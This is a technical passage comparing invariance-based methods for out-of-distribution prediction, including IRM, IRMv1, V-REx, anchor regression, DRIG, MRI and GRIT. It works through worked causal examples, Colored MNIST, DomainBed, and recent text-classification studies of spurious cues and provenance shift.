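The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ both have variance $s$, and $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1. The two training environments have $s=10$ and $s=20$. There are four possible sets of covariates:

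| Regression of Y on | Coefficients at $s=10$ | Coefficients at $s=20$ | Errors at $s=10$ and $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no covariate | none | none | 20 and 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Apart from the regression on no covariate, which always predicts zero, only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. Its error is more than ten times that of the regression on both covariates, but interventions on $X_2$ do not affect it. Pooled OLS has coefficients 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$. If a new environment adds $t$ to $X_2$, the error of pooled OLS at $s=15$ is $0.94+0.88\,t^2$. This exceeds the invariant predictor's error of 15 once $t$ is above 4, which is less than one standard deviation of $X_2$.

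Group DRO doesn't find the invariant predictor either. The environment with $s=20$ has the larger error, so group DRO returns the coefficients for that environment, 0.048 and 0.952. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of a worst-case problem like this is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors; here, no weighting of the two environments gives $X_2$ a coefficient of zero.

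### From the objective to the IRMv1 penalty

The IRM objective is hard to optimise because every step in Φ requires solving a separate problem for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, starting from a linear classifier with squared error. The best classifier in environment $e$ is then

$$w_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\Phi\Phi^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y].$$

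The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$, but it behaves badly. In the example, take the features $(X_1,\,cX_2)$ and the classifier $(1,0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation keeps. For $c\neq0$ the best classifier is

$$w_e=\Big(\tfrac{1}{s+1},\ \tfrac{s}{c\,(s+1)}\Big).$$

Its second entry grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, but the penalty drops suddenly to zero at $c=0$, the correct answer. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the solution.

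Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives a different penalty,

$$\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]\,\big\rVert^2,$$

which is also zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. In the example it equals $c^2s^2$, a smooth function with its minimum at $c=0$.

In this version, the optimiser can still shrink the penalty towards zero without making anything invariant. Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the classifier by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by 100. Fixing the classifier $w$ prevents this without restricting the possible predictors, because any change to the classifier can be made in the representation instead.

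The last step fixes $w$ to the single number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. This is enough for linear predictors. A coefficient vector $v$ comes from some linear representation with a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if $v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0$ for every $e$, and this expression is the derivative of $R_e(wv)$ with respect to the number $w$ at $w=1$. The result is IRMv1:

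$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The formula works for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. For squared error with prediction $f=\Phi(X)$, the derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(Y-f)]$, so the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$. This means that multiplying all predictions in environment $e$ by a common factor cannot lower the error there.

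In the example, a predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$ has zero penalty when

$$s\big[(b_1+b_2)^2+b_2^2-b_1-2b_2\big]+b_2^2=0.$$

This can hold at both $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if $b_2=0$, and then $b_1$ must be 0 or 1. The training error rules out the zero predictor, which leaves the causal coefficients, $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0$.

The zero predictor satisfies the scale condition in every dataset. The other solutions may form several disconnected pieces, so the problem isn't convex and the result can depend on where the optimisation starts. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that every predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint also satisfies the scale condition, but some predictors satisfy only the scale condition.

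### The training loop

Arjovsky and colleagues give a short program for a version of the example with two causes and two effects. The two environments have noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, with 10,000 rows each. The program works as follows:

1. Set all four coefficients of Φ to 1, and create a number $w=1$ for which the software tracks derivatives.
2. In each environment, shuffle the rows and compute the squared error of the prediction $w\,\Phi(x)$ for every row.
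3. Split these errors into two halves. Average each half, differentiate each average with respect to $w$, and multiply the two derivatives. The product is the penalty for this environment.
4. Add up the mean errors and the penalties over the environments, with a weight of $10^{-5}$ on the errors, which corresponds to $\lambda=100{,}000$.
5. Take a gradient step on Φ, leave $w$ at 1, and return to step 2. The program runs 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001.

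Step 3 uses two halves because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average, by the variance of the estimate. The product of two independent estimates has the right average, although it can be negative in a single step. Step 5 differentiates the penalty with respect to Φ, so the software must keep the calculation of the first derivative in memory. For a neural network, Φ is the whole network and the other steps stay the same.

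### Five properties to hold equal

Invariant causal prediction is older and stricter than IRM. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that for some set of covariates, the residual of Y is independent of those covariates and has the same distribution in every environment. They test every set of covariates for this property. In a yeast experiment, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in cells with other genes knocked out than in unmodified cells, so the empty set failed. After conditioning on the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

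The direct causes of Y pass the test if no environment acts on Y itself and no hidden confounder affects both Y and its causes. The method does not require knowing which variables the environments act on. But the number of covariate sets to test doubles with each added covariate, and the covariates must be meaningful on their own, unlike individual pixels.

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) equalises only the size of the error. It minimises the training error plus β times the variance of the errors across environments (Krueger et al., 2020, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*). As β grows, the errors must become equal, even if this requires predicting worse in the easiest environment.

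That is a problem when some environments are noisier than others. In the small model of drug dose and hidden illness, suppose one hospital prescribes at level 0 and its laboratory adds noise of variance 9 to the blood value, while another prescribes at level 1 without this noise. The errors of $bX$ are $2u^2-4u+14$ and $3u^2-4u+5$, where $u=b-1$, and they are equal at $u=\pm3$. For large β, V-REx therefore chooses $b=4$, with an error of 20 at both hospitals, although the causal coefficient, $b=1$, has errors of 14 and 5. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a poor fit from noise, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are inherently harder.

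Anchor regression and DRIG also become invariance conditions when γ grows without limit. The table compares the five conditions, and its last three columns show whether the causal coefficients satisfy each one. In the first two of these columns, the environments act only on the covariates.

| Method | Held equal across environments | No hidden confounder | Hidden confounder | No hidden confounder, but the noise variance of Y changes |
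|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | distribution of Y given the chosen covariates | yes | no | no |
| IRM | best predictor on the chosen features | yes | no | yes |
| V-REx | risk | yes | yes | no |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | mean residual, which must be zero | yes | yes | yes |
| DRIG, γ → ∞ | loss gradient, on weighted average equal to that of the reference | yes | yes | only if Y affects no covariate |

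The small model shows why the methods differ under hidden confounding. The residual of the causal coefficient is $Y-X=2H+\varepsilon_Y$. At every prescribing level $t$, this residual has mean 0 and variance 5, and its expected product with $X$ is 2. So the mean residual, the risk and the gradient are the same at every hospital. But the mean residual among patients who receive dose $x$ is $x-t$, because the same dose indicates a more severe illness at a hospital that prescribes less. The distribution of $Y$ given $X$ therefore changes with $t$, and so does the best predictor.

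Shen and colleagues compare all of these conditions except the one on the mean residual. They conclude that the causal coefficients satisfy the DRIG condition under the weakest assumptions. The coefficients can satisfy it even if the environments also act on Y, provided that the effects on X and Y balance out in the weighted average. However, satisfying a condition is not enough to identify the causal coefficients, because other coefficients may satisfy it too.

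### IRM on the hospital example

The small model's two training hospitals, at $A=+1$ and $A=-1$, have different mean doses, but $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=3$ and $\mathbb{E}[XY]=5$ at both. For a predictor $bX$ without an intercept, the IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero at each hospital only when $5b=3b^2$, so $b$ must be 0 or 5/3. The OLS coefficient is 5/3, so it has no penalty, while the causal coefficient has a penalty of 16 at each hospital. Since 5/3 also minimises the training error, IRMv1 returns it for every λ.

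Once the classifier includes an intercept, no linear representation satisfies the IRM constraint. X fails because the best linear predictor is $2X-1$ at the first hospital and $2X+1$ at the second, and discarding X fails because the mean of Y is $+1$ at one hospital and $-1$ at the other. Some step functions of the dose do satisfy the constraint, but only because the steps can be placed to suit these two prescribing levels. One of them, with steps at 0 and about ±0.48, has an error of 7.5, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient.

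Adding a constant to Φ does not help IRMv1, because its penalty tests only the scale of the predictions. OLS with an intercept still gives a slope of 5/3 and a constant of 0, with zero penalty. To test the constant too, one can add a second fixed number to the prediction and penalise the derivative with respect to it. That derivative is zero when the mean residual is zero at each hospital, which is the anchor regression condition at infinite γ and holds only at a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. The scale condition requires a slope of 5/3 or 0, so no predictor satisfies both conditions. With both penalties and a very large λ, the slope is 1.64.

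Adding a third hospital at $A=0$, which fixed DRIG in the earlier calculation, makes IRMv1 worse. The scale condition requires $b=2$ at this hospital and $b=5/3$ at the other two, so only the zero predictor satisfies it everywhere. V-REx improves because the errors differ by $t^2u^2$ and are equal only at the causal coefficient, $u=0$.

The next table gives the limits of all five methods as the penalty weight or radius becomes very large. The last column gives the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the example with a cause and an effect.

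| Method | Hospitals at −1 and +1 | Hospitals at −1, 0 and +1 | Cause and effect of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | no set passes | no set passes | no set passes |
| IRMv1 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| V-REx | 1.67 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Anchor regression | 1 | 1 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| DRIG | 1.67 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the last column, only IRMv1 recovers the causal coefficients. Anchor regression returns the OLS solution because the environments have equal means. V-REx and DRIG give the effect $X_2$ a coefficient of 1 because the residual is then $-\varepsilon_2$, which has variance 1 in both environments.

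The best of these predictors depends on the next environment. If that environment differs only in $s$, as the training environments do, using $X_2$ as the prediction of Y has an error of 1, while using $X_1$ has an error of $s$. If it changes how $X_2$ is generated, predicting by $X_2$ can fail badly, while predicting by $X_1$ is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues want to cover such changes too, although neither training environment contains one.

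"Invariant" is therefore an incomplete description of a predictor, because a user also needs to know which property is invariant and which changes between environments would preserve it.

### The limit of anchor regression

At infinite γ, anchor regression makes the mean residual zero for every value of the anchor if and only if adding the column $\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)$ to the matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(A,X)$ does not raise its rank. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition, and a user can test it on the training data.

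Under this condition the limit is replicable. Suppose a second study has the same structural equations, shifts in the same directions but with any distribution, and a noise covariance that differs at most by a constant factor. Then its limiting coefficients are the same as in the first study. The coefficients at a finite radius generally differ. If the two hospitals prescribe at $-r$ and $+r$, the coefficient is

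$$b^\gamma=\frac{\gamma r^2+4}{\gamma r^2+2}.$$

At $\gamma=5$ this is 1.29 for $r=1$ and 1.09 for $r=2$, but it tends to 1 for every $r>0$ as $\gamma \to \infty$. Replicability also holds when the anchor affects Y or the hidden confounder directly, so it does not imply that the limit is causal.

### The limit of DRIG

Let $D=\sum_e\omega_e(G^e-G^0)$ be the average increase in the second moments of (X, Y) over the reference environment. For very large γ the increase dominates the DRIG equations, and the coefficients must satisfy $D_{xx}b=D_{xy}$. Shen and colleagues prove that when a reference environment exists, this equation always has a solution. If it has several, DRIG converges to the one with the lowest error in the reference environment. If $D_{xx}$ is invertible, the solution is unique and equals

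$$b^\infty=b^\star+D_{xx}^{-1}\big(C_xL_{xy}+C_{xy}L_y\big),$$

where $b^\star$ holds the causal coefficients. $L_{xy}$ is the average increase in the expected product of the noise in X and the noise in Y, and $L_y$ is the increase in the second moment of the noise in Y. $C_x$ and $C_{xy}$ are the total effects of the two kinds of noise on the covariates.

The formula follows because the residual of the causal coefficients is the noise $\varepsilon_Y$, so $D_{xy}-D_{xx}b^\star$ is the average increase in $\mathbb{E}[X\varepsilon_Y]$. Substituting $X=C_x\varepsilon_X+C_{xy}\varepsilon_Y$ gives the term in brackets.

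DRIG thus recovers the causal coefficients under two conditions:

- The environments do not act on Y or on the hidden confounders, so $L_{xy}$ and $L_y$ are zero.
- The environments together increase the second moments of the covariate noise in every direction.

Hidden confounding alone is not a problem. The second condition can hold with just two environments, a reference and one that adds independent variation to every covariate, whereas anchor regression needs more environments than covariates. Under these two conditions, DRIG's worst-case error converges to the variance of the noise in Y, which is 5 in the small model.

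When the conditions fail, the formula gives the bias. For hospitals that differ in how ill their patients are, $D_{xx}^{-1}L_{xy}=2$, which gives the coefficient of 3 found earlier. In the example with a cause and an effect, the environments change the noise in Y, and Y affects $X_2$. The bias is $(-1,1)$, so the coefficients are $(0,1)$ instead of the causal $(1,0)$. If Y affected no covariate and the environments acted on Y independently of X, DRIG would still recover the causal coefficients, but the worst-case error would grow without limit.

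With two environments, the limit of DRIG is an earlier estimator, which Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, derived from the requirement that $\mathbb{E}[X(Y-X^\top b)]$ be the same in both. It is easy to compute by hand for one covariate. From the hospitals at 0 and $+1$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_1[XY]-\mathbb{E}_0[XY]}{\mathbb{E}_1[X^2]-\mathbb{E}_0[X^2]}=\frac{5-4}{3-2}=1.$$

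The estimator also provides asymptotic confidence intervals for the causal coefficients when there are few covariates. With more than two environments, DRIG requires only that the weighted average of the gradients match the reference, which is weaker than requiring equal gradients in every environment.

### What γ measures and λ does not

In anchor regression, γ sets the size of the covered shifts, so a user who expects a hospital at level 2 in the small model can work out that $\gamma=4$ is enough. No such calculation exists for λ in IRM. A finite λ allows some violation of the invariance condition, but it does not correspond to any set of test distributions. With the two hospitals at $-1$ and $+1$, changing λ has no effect.

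λ even depends on the units of Y. If the laboratory reports the blood value in units half as large, all the numbers double. The squared errors become four times as large and the squared derivatives 16 times as large, so the same λ weighs the penalty four times as heavily. Anchor regression and DRIG avoid this problem, because every term in their objectives becomes four times as large.

The weight β in V-REx depends on units in the same way. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, criticise V-REx for lacking a theoretical justification. They change its penalty slightly and use theory to derive a scheme for tuning the weight.

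Krueger and colleagues also propose a minimax version, MM-REx, whose parameter is easier to interpret. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, over weights that add up to 1 and are each at least $\lambda_{\min}$. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ it is group DRO. Negative values allow combinations that are not mixtures of the training environments, and as $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the risks must become equal.

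MM-REx coincides with DRIG when there are two equally weighted environments and one is a valid reference. The other environment's risk $R_1$ is then larger than the reference risk $R_0$ for every linear predictor, so the MM-REx objective is $(1-\lambda_{\min})R_1+\lambda_{\min}R_0$. This is the DRIG objective with radius $\gamma=2(1-\lambda_{\min})$, so $\gamma=5$ corresponds to $\lambda_{\min}=-1.5$. DRIG's bound on the size of the shift therefore also applies to MM-REx in this two-environment setting.

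## Testing whether IRM's guarantee holds

IRM protects against shifts of any size only if a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear models.

### The linear theorem

Suppose Y is a linear function of some stable features $Z_1$ plus independent noise ε with mean zero. The user doesn't see $Z_1$ directly. The $d$ observed covariates are linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and other features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in ways that change between environments. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from the covariates. Now take a linear representation Φ of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the covariates, and suppose that one classifier on Φ is optimal in every training environment. The theorem states that this classifier is also optimal in every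 other environment of the model, provided that the number of training environments exceeds

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

and that the environments are diverse enough. Diversity here means that, for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$ from the different environments span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Each environment has to add a restriction that the others do not already imply. Two random halves of one dataset fail this condition because they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by some recorded variable can create diversity, but it can also destroy the stable relation that IRM is looking for.

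The number of environments that IRM's guarantee requires depends mostly on how many directions the representation has to discard. With 100 covariates, discarding 50 directions takes more than 52 environments. The intensive-care data has nine databases, and nine environments are enough to discard seven directions.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated ten causes and ten effects of Y in three environments, although the theorem requires 13. IRMv1 still estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants of the simulation, including those with hidden confounders. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that two environments are often enough, but they could not prove a comparable theorem for nonlinear models.

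The theorem also assumes that the user already has a representation of rank $r$ that satisfies the constraint. It does not show that minimising the IRM objective leads to one of high enough rank.

### Colored MNIST

Most of the early evidence for IRM with neural networks came from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
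2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour each image red or green to match its final label, then switch the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Its colour predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment.

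| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

A model that uses only shape and colour can reach an average training accuracy of at most 85%, so the ERM network must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. IRMv1 mostly ignored the colour, but its accuracy was about eight points below that of the best invariant model.

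The tuning makes this result weaker evidence than it looks. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRMv1 settings were chosen for the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. So the experiment shows that good settings exist, but a user without test data might not find them. A reimplementation on GitHub, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, came close to the published accuracies only after many hyperparameter trials, and its training was unstable across random seeds. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy.

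### More unstable features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study classification with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the stable features have a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$, which is the same in every environment. The $d_e$ unstable features have a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ may change between environments. The covariates are a linear mixture of the stable and unstable features.

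If there are more than $d_e$ training environments, apart from degenerate cases, every linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the unstable features. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and their means are linearly independent, the best IRM solution uses unstable features. The proof looks for a direction $p$ in the unstable features and a number $m$ with

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,m\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

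The combination $p^\top z_e$ then has the same best coefficient, $2m$, in every training environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint even though it is unstable. The vector $p$ must satisfy one equation per environment and has one entry per unstable feature, so a solution exists as long as the environments do not outnumber the unstable features.

For example, a dataset could have one stable feature with mean $y$ and two unstable ones, all with variance 1. The means of the unstable features are $y\cdot(2,1)$ in the first environment and $y\cdot(1,2)$ in the second. Their sum has mean $3y$ in both, so the same coefficient on the sum is optimal in both. A predictor that uses the sum and the stable feature is 99% accurate in both environments, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so IRM selects it. Its accuracy falls to 7% in a new environment where the unstable features have means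 $y\cdot(-2,-1)$.

A third training environment with means $y\cdot(1,-1)$ would prevent this, because the sum carries no information about the label in that environment. One with means $y\cdot(1.5,1.5)$ would not help, because the sum still has mean $3y$. Two similar hospitals may therefore provide only one useful environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove similar results for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM. They require slightly fewer environments than Arjovsky and colleagues do, and in their model that number is also necessary. Images or long patient records could easily have hundreds of unstable features.

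### Nonlinear predictors far from the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the unstable features' mean for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of the training points.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features alone.
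3. Outside the balls, use all features, with the coefficients that ERM would choose.

With 100 unstable features of variance 1, a typical point is 10 units from its mean. If the balls around the training means have a radius of 14, fewer than four training points in a million fall outside them. The predictor therefore has almost no IRM penalty, and no one could distinguish it from the invariant predictor with a sample of realistic size. But if the new environment's mean is at least 34 units from both training environments' means, the predictor equals ERM on about 98% of the new points. If the correlation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on almost all of the new points.

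This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training a network would find it. Still, it shows that the argument for linear models, in which each environment removes one degree of freedom, does not extend to flexible models. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that for IRM to work, the training environments have to nearly cover the space of possible ones, in which case ERM would also do well.

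Kamath and colleagues note that this example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a version that can arise in practice. IRM's performance can drop sharply when the spurious features are strongly correlated with both the label and the environment, because a network can then recognise the environment from the input and give different feature values to different environments. The IRM constraint applies only to feature values that environments share, so it has no effect when they share none.

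### When the scale penalty accepts the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also fail when there are many environments, because its penalty tests only the scale of the predictions. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The shape bit $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability 0.1 in every environment, and the colour bit $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which varies between environments. By symmetry, two numbers, $a$ and $c$, describe the predictors of interest. If $X_1=1$, the prediction is $a$ when the colour agrees with the shape and $c$ when it does not. If $X_1=-1$, the predictions are $-a$ and $-c$. A predictor that ignores colour has $a=c$.

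The IRMv1 scale condition for squared error, $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$, here becomes

$$(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,c=(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,c^2.$$

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so if it holds at two values of β it holds at all of them, and further environments add no restriction. The equation has four solutions: the zero predictor, the invariant predictor with $a=c=0.8$, and two that use colour, $(0.96,\,0.29)$ and $(0.29,\,0.96)$. A large λ restricts IRMv1 to these four, from which it selects the one with the lowest training error.

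Kamath and colleagues trained with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 and tested at β = 0.9. The losses in the table are half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | $a$ and $c$ | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 and 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 and 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

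IRMv1 depends on the colour more than ERM does, and raising λ increases that dependence. Adding environments helps only if it raises the average β above about 0.29.

The failure affects only the confidence of the predictions. All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions and are 90% accurate in every environment. The failure would matter for a mortality score that doctors read as a probability.

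The two wrong solutions exist only when the shape bit differs from the label less than about 14.6% of the time. Colored MNIST uses 25%, so this problem could not have appeared in the original experiment. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured image version of the failing case, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. It did about as well as ERM, which was still better than the exact calculation predicts for IRMv1.

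Full IRM gives the right answer in this example, but it can fail in others. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where θ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, although its worst-case loss over the whole family is higher.

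Sampling error causes a more common problem. Kamath and colleagues took a case with three training environments where IRMv1 has a good invariant solution, and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005, as random sampling might. Only the zero predictor then met the scale condition exactly in all three environments. With a finite sample, λ should therefore not be extremely large, and it can safely increase only as the sample grows. This may also be why the GitHub network collapsed to a constant.

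### Proposed repairs

Whether IRM can beat ERM depends on the kind of shift. If only the distribution of the covariates changes and the relation between Y and all the covariates stays the same, a flexible ERM model learns the same function as IRM given enough data. If some covariates are effects of Y, more data does not remove ERM's dependence on them, and IRM can do better. Kamath and colleagues report that Ahuja and others bounded the number of samples IRM needs when its constraint has to hold only approximately, and found that IRM can beat ERM only if the training environments overlap substantially.

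Ahuja and others also proposed adding an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours features carrying as little information as possible. They hoped it would remove unstable features that the IRM constraint fails to exclude. Its simplest form, a penalty on the variance of the predictions, would not fix the failure in the two-bit example. Every predictor that meets the scale condition has a loss of $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[f^2])$, so the one with the lowest loss also has the largest variance. A small variance penalty doesn't change the ranking of these predictors, and a large one makes the zero predictor optimal.

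Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, argue that IRMv1 fails because $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$, the right-hand side of its condition, itself changes between environments. Their alternative, called MRI, requires the mean prediction for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f\mid Y]$, to be the same in every environment. The practical version requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY]\ \text{ be equal in all training environments.}$$

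In the two-bit example, $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=(0.9-\beta)a+(\beta-0.1)c$. This is the same at two values of β only if $a=c$, and minimising the error then gives $a=c=0.8$, the invariant predictor. The condition that $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ be equal across environments is linear in the predictor, so with squared error and a linear model the problem is convex and any local minimum is also global. For linear mixtures of stable and unstable features, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI discards all unstable features if there are more environments than unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues require the same number of environments, but their result also assumes normal noise. Huh and Baidya also report near-optimal accuracy on image problems.

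MRI requires Y to have the same distribution in all environments, which is not true in most of the earlier examples. At the hospitals that prescribe at $-1$, 0 and $+1$, $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ is 5, 4 and 5, so the only predictor $bX$ that satisfies MRI is $b=0$. MRI also returns the zero predictor in the example with a cause and an effect of Y, where IRMv1 finds the causal coefficients. MRI is therefore unsuitable when the proportion of sick patients is expected to differ between hospitals.

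### DomainBed and the importance of tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, published the DomainBed benchmark in 2020. It compares methods under the same training protocol, with a random search over each method's hyperparameters. ERM, with current networks and data augmentation, performed as well as the best specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Kamath and colleagues cite DomainBed as showing that IRM's performance often depends critically on λ, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

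Later work on text suggests that IRM's performance also depends on how the environments are defined. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe a 2021 study in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

### Text shortcuts in 2026

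Grunenwald and colleagues built such environments from book reviews, news articles and film descriptions by creating a misleading cue in each, such as an inserted word or the length of the text. The cue arose in one of three ways: the label generated it, a hidden variable affected both, or selective sampling linked the two. The cue's strength differed between two training environments, and its relation to the label reversed in the test data. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed.

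IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data. Its test accuracy increased with the difference in cue strength between the two environments, and without any difference it behaved like ERM. Two environments may have been enough because each experiment had essentially one cue to discard, whereas a real change of source might bring hundreds of unstable features.

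Two details make the nine wins weaker evidence. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 based on accuracy on the reversed test distribution, which a user would not have. In their appendix's hyperparameter search, unlike in the main results, ERM beats every IRMv1 setting in all 12 comparisons with a hidden confounder.

They also tested less artificial cues. In a collection of biographies, gender predicted profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the relation was reversed in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 increased accuracy from 43% to 79%, and accuracy improved for every pair. Results were more mixed on film reviews with inserted actor names. With λ = 100, IRMv1 raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57% to 67%, but its accuracy over all test reviews was 70%, compared with 74% for ERM.

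### Changes in the link between source and label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 methods on provenance shift, a change in how common each label is at each data source. For example, a clinic may first collect notes only from patients with suspected drug abuse and later from all its patients. A model that relies on the clinic's writing style will then overestimate drug abuse there.

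In the training data, the positive label was four times as common at one source as at the other, and in the test data the ratio was reversed. Tan and colleagues ran each method with 16 random hyperparameter settings and five random seeds, and compared the settings by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
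|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Downsampling discards training examples until the label is equally common at both sources, then runs ERM. It needs the same source labels as IRM and outperformed IRM on all three datasets. IRM's advantage over ERM was within the variation between seeds.

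The results of Grunenwald and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues probably differ because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions equal across environments. In the data of Tan and colleagues, about 80% of the examples are positive at one source and 20% at the other. If a text's content favours neither label, the best estimate of the probability that it is positive is about 80% at the first source and 20% at the second, so no predictor based on the text's content is optimal at both. Grunenwald and colleagues warn of this conflict in an appendix, for tasks in which the label generates the text.

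### GRIT and the return of shift size

Bai, Currie and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *GRIT*, obtain invariance from pairs of inputs instead of environments. A pair shows the same content with something irrelevant changed, such as one bird against two backgrounds. GRIT works on the output of a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed:

1. Subtract the features of the two members of each pair.
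2. Average the products of these differences to get their second-moment matrix.
3. Find the $r$ directions in which the differences vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.
4. Remove these directions from the features of every training example.
5. Fit a predictor to what remains, with ERM or another objective, and choose $r$ on validation data.

The guarantee assumes that the label's distribution given some linear projection of the features is the same in every environment. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the space of the remaining, unstable directions, and let $P_\mathcal{U}w$ be the part of the coefficient vector $w$ that lies in it. For logistic loss, the risk $R_q$ in a new environment and the training risk $R_p$ satisfy

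$$R_q(w)\ \le\ R_p(w)+C(w)+\rho\,\lVert P_\mathcal{U}w\rVert.$$

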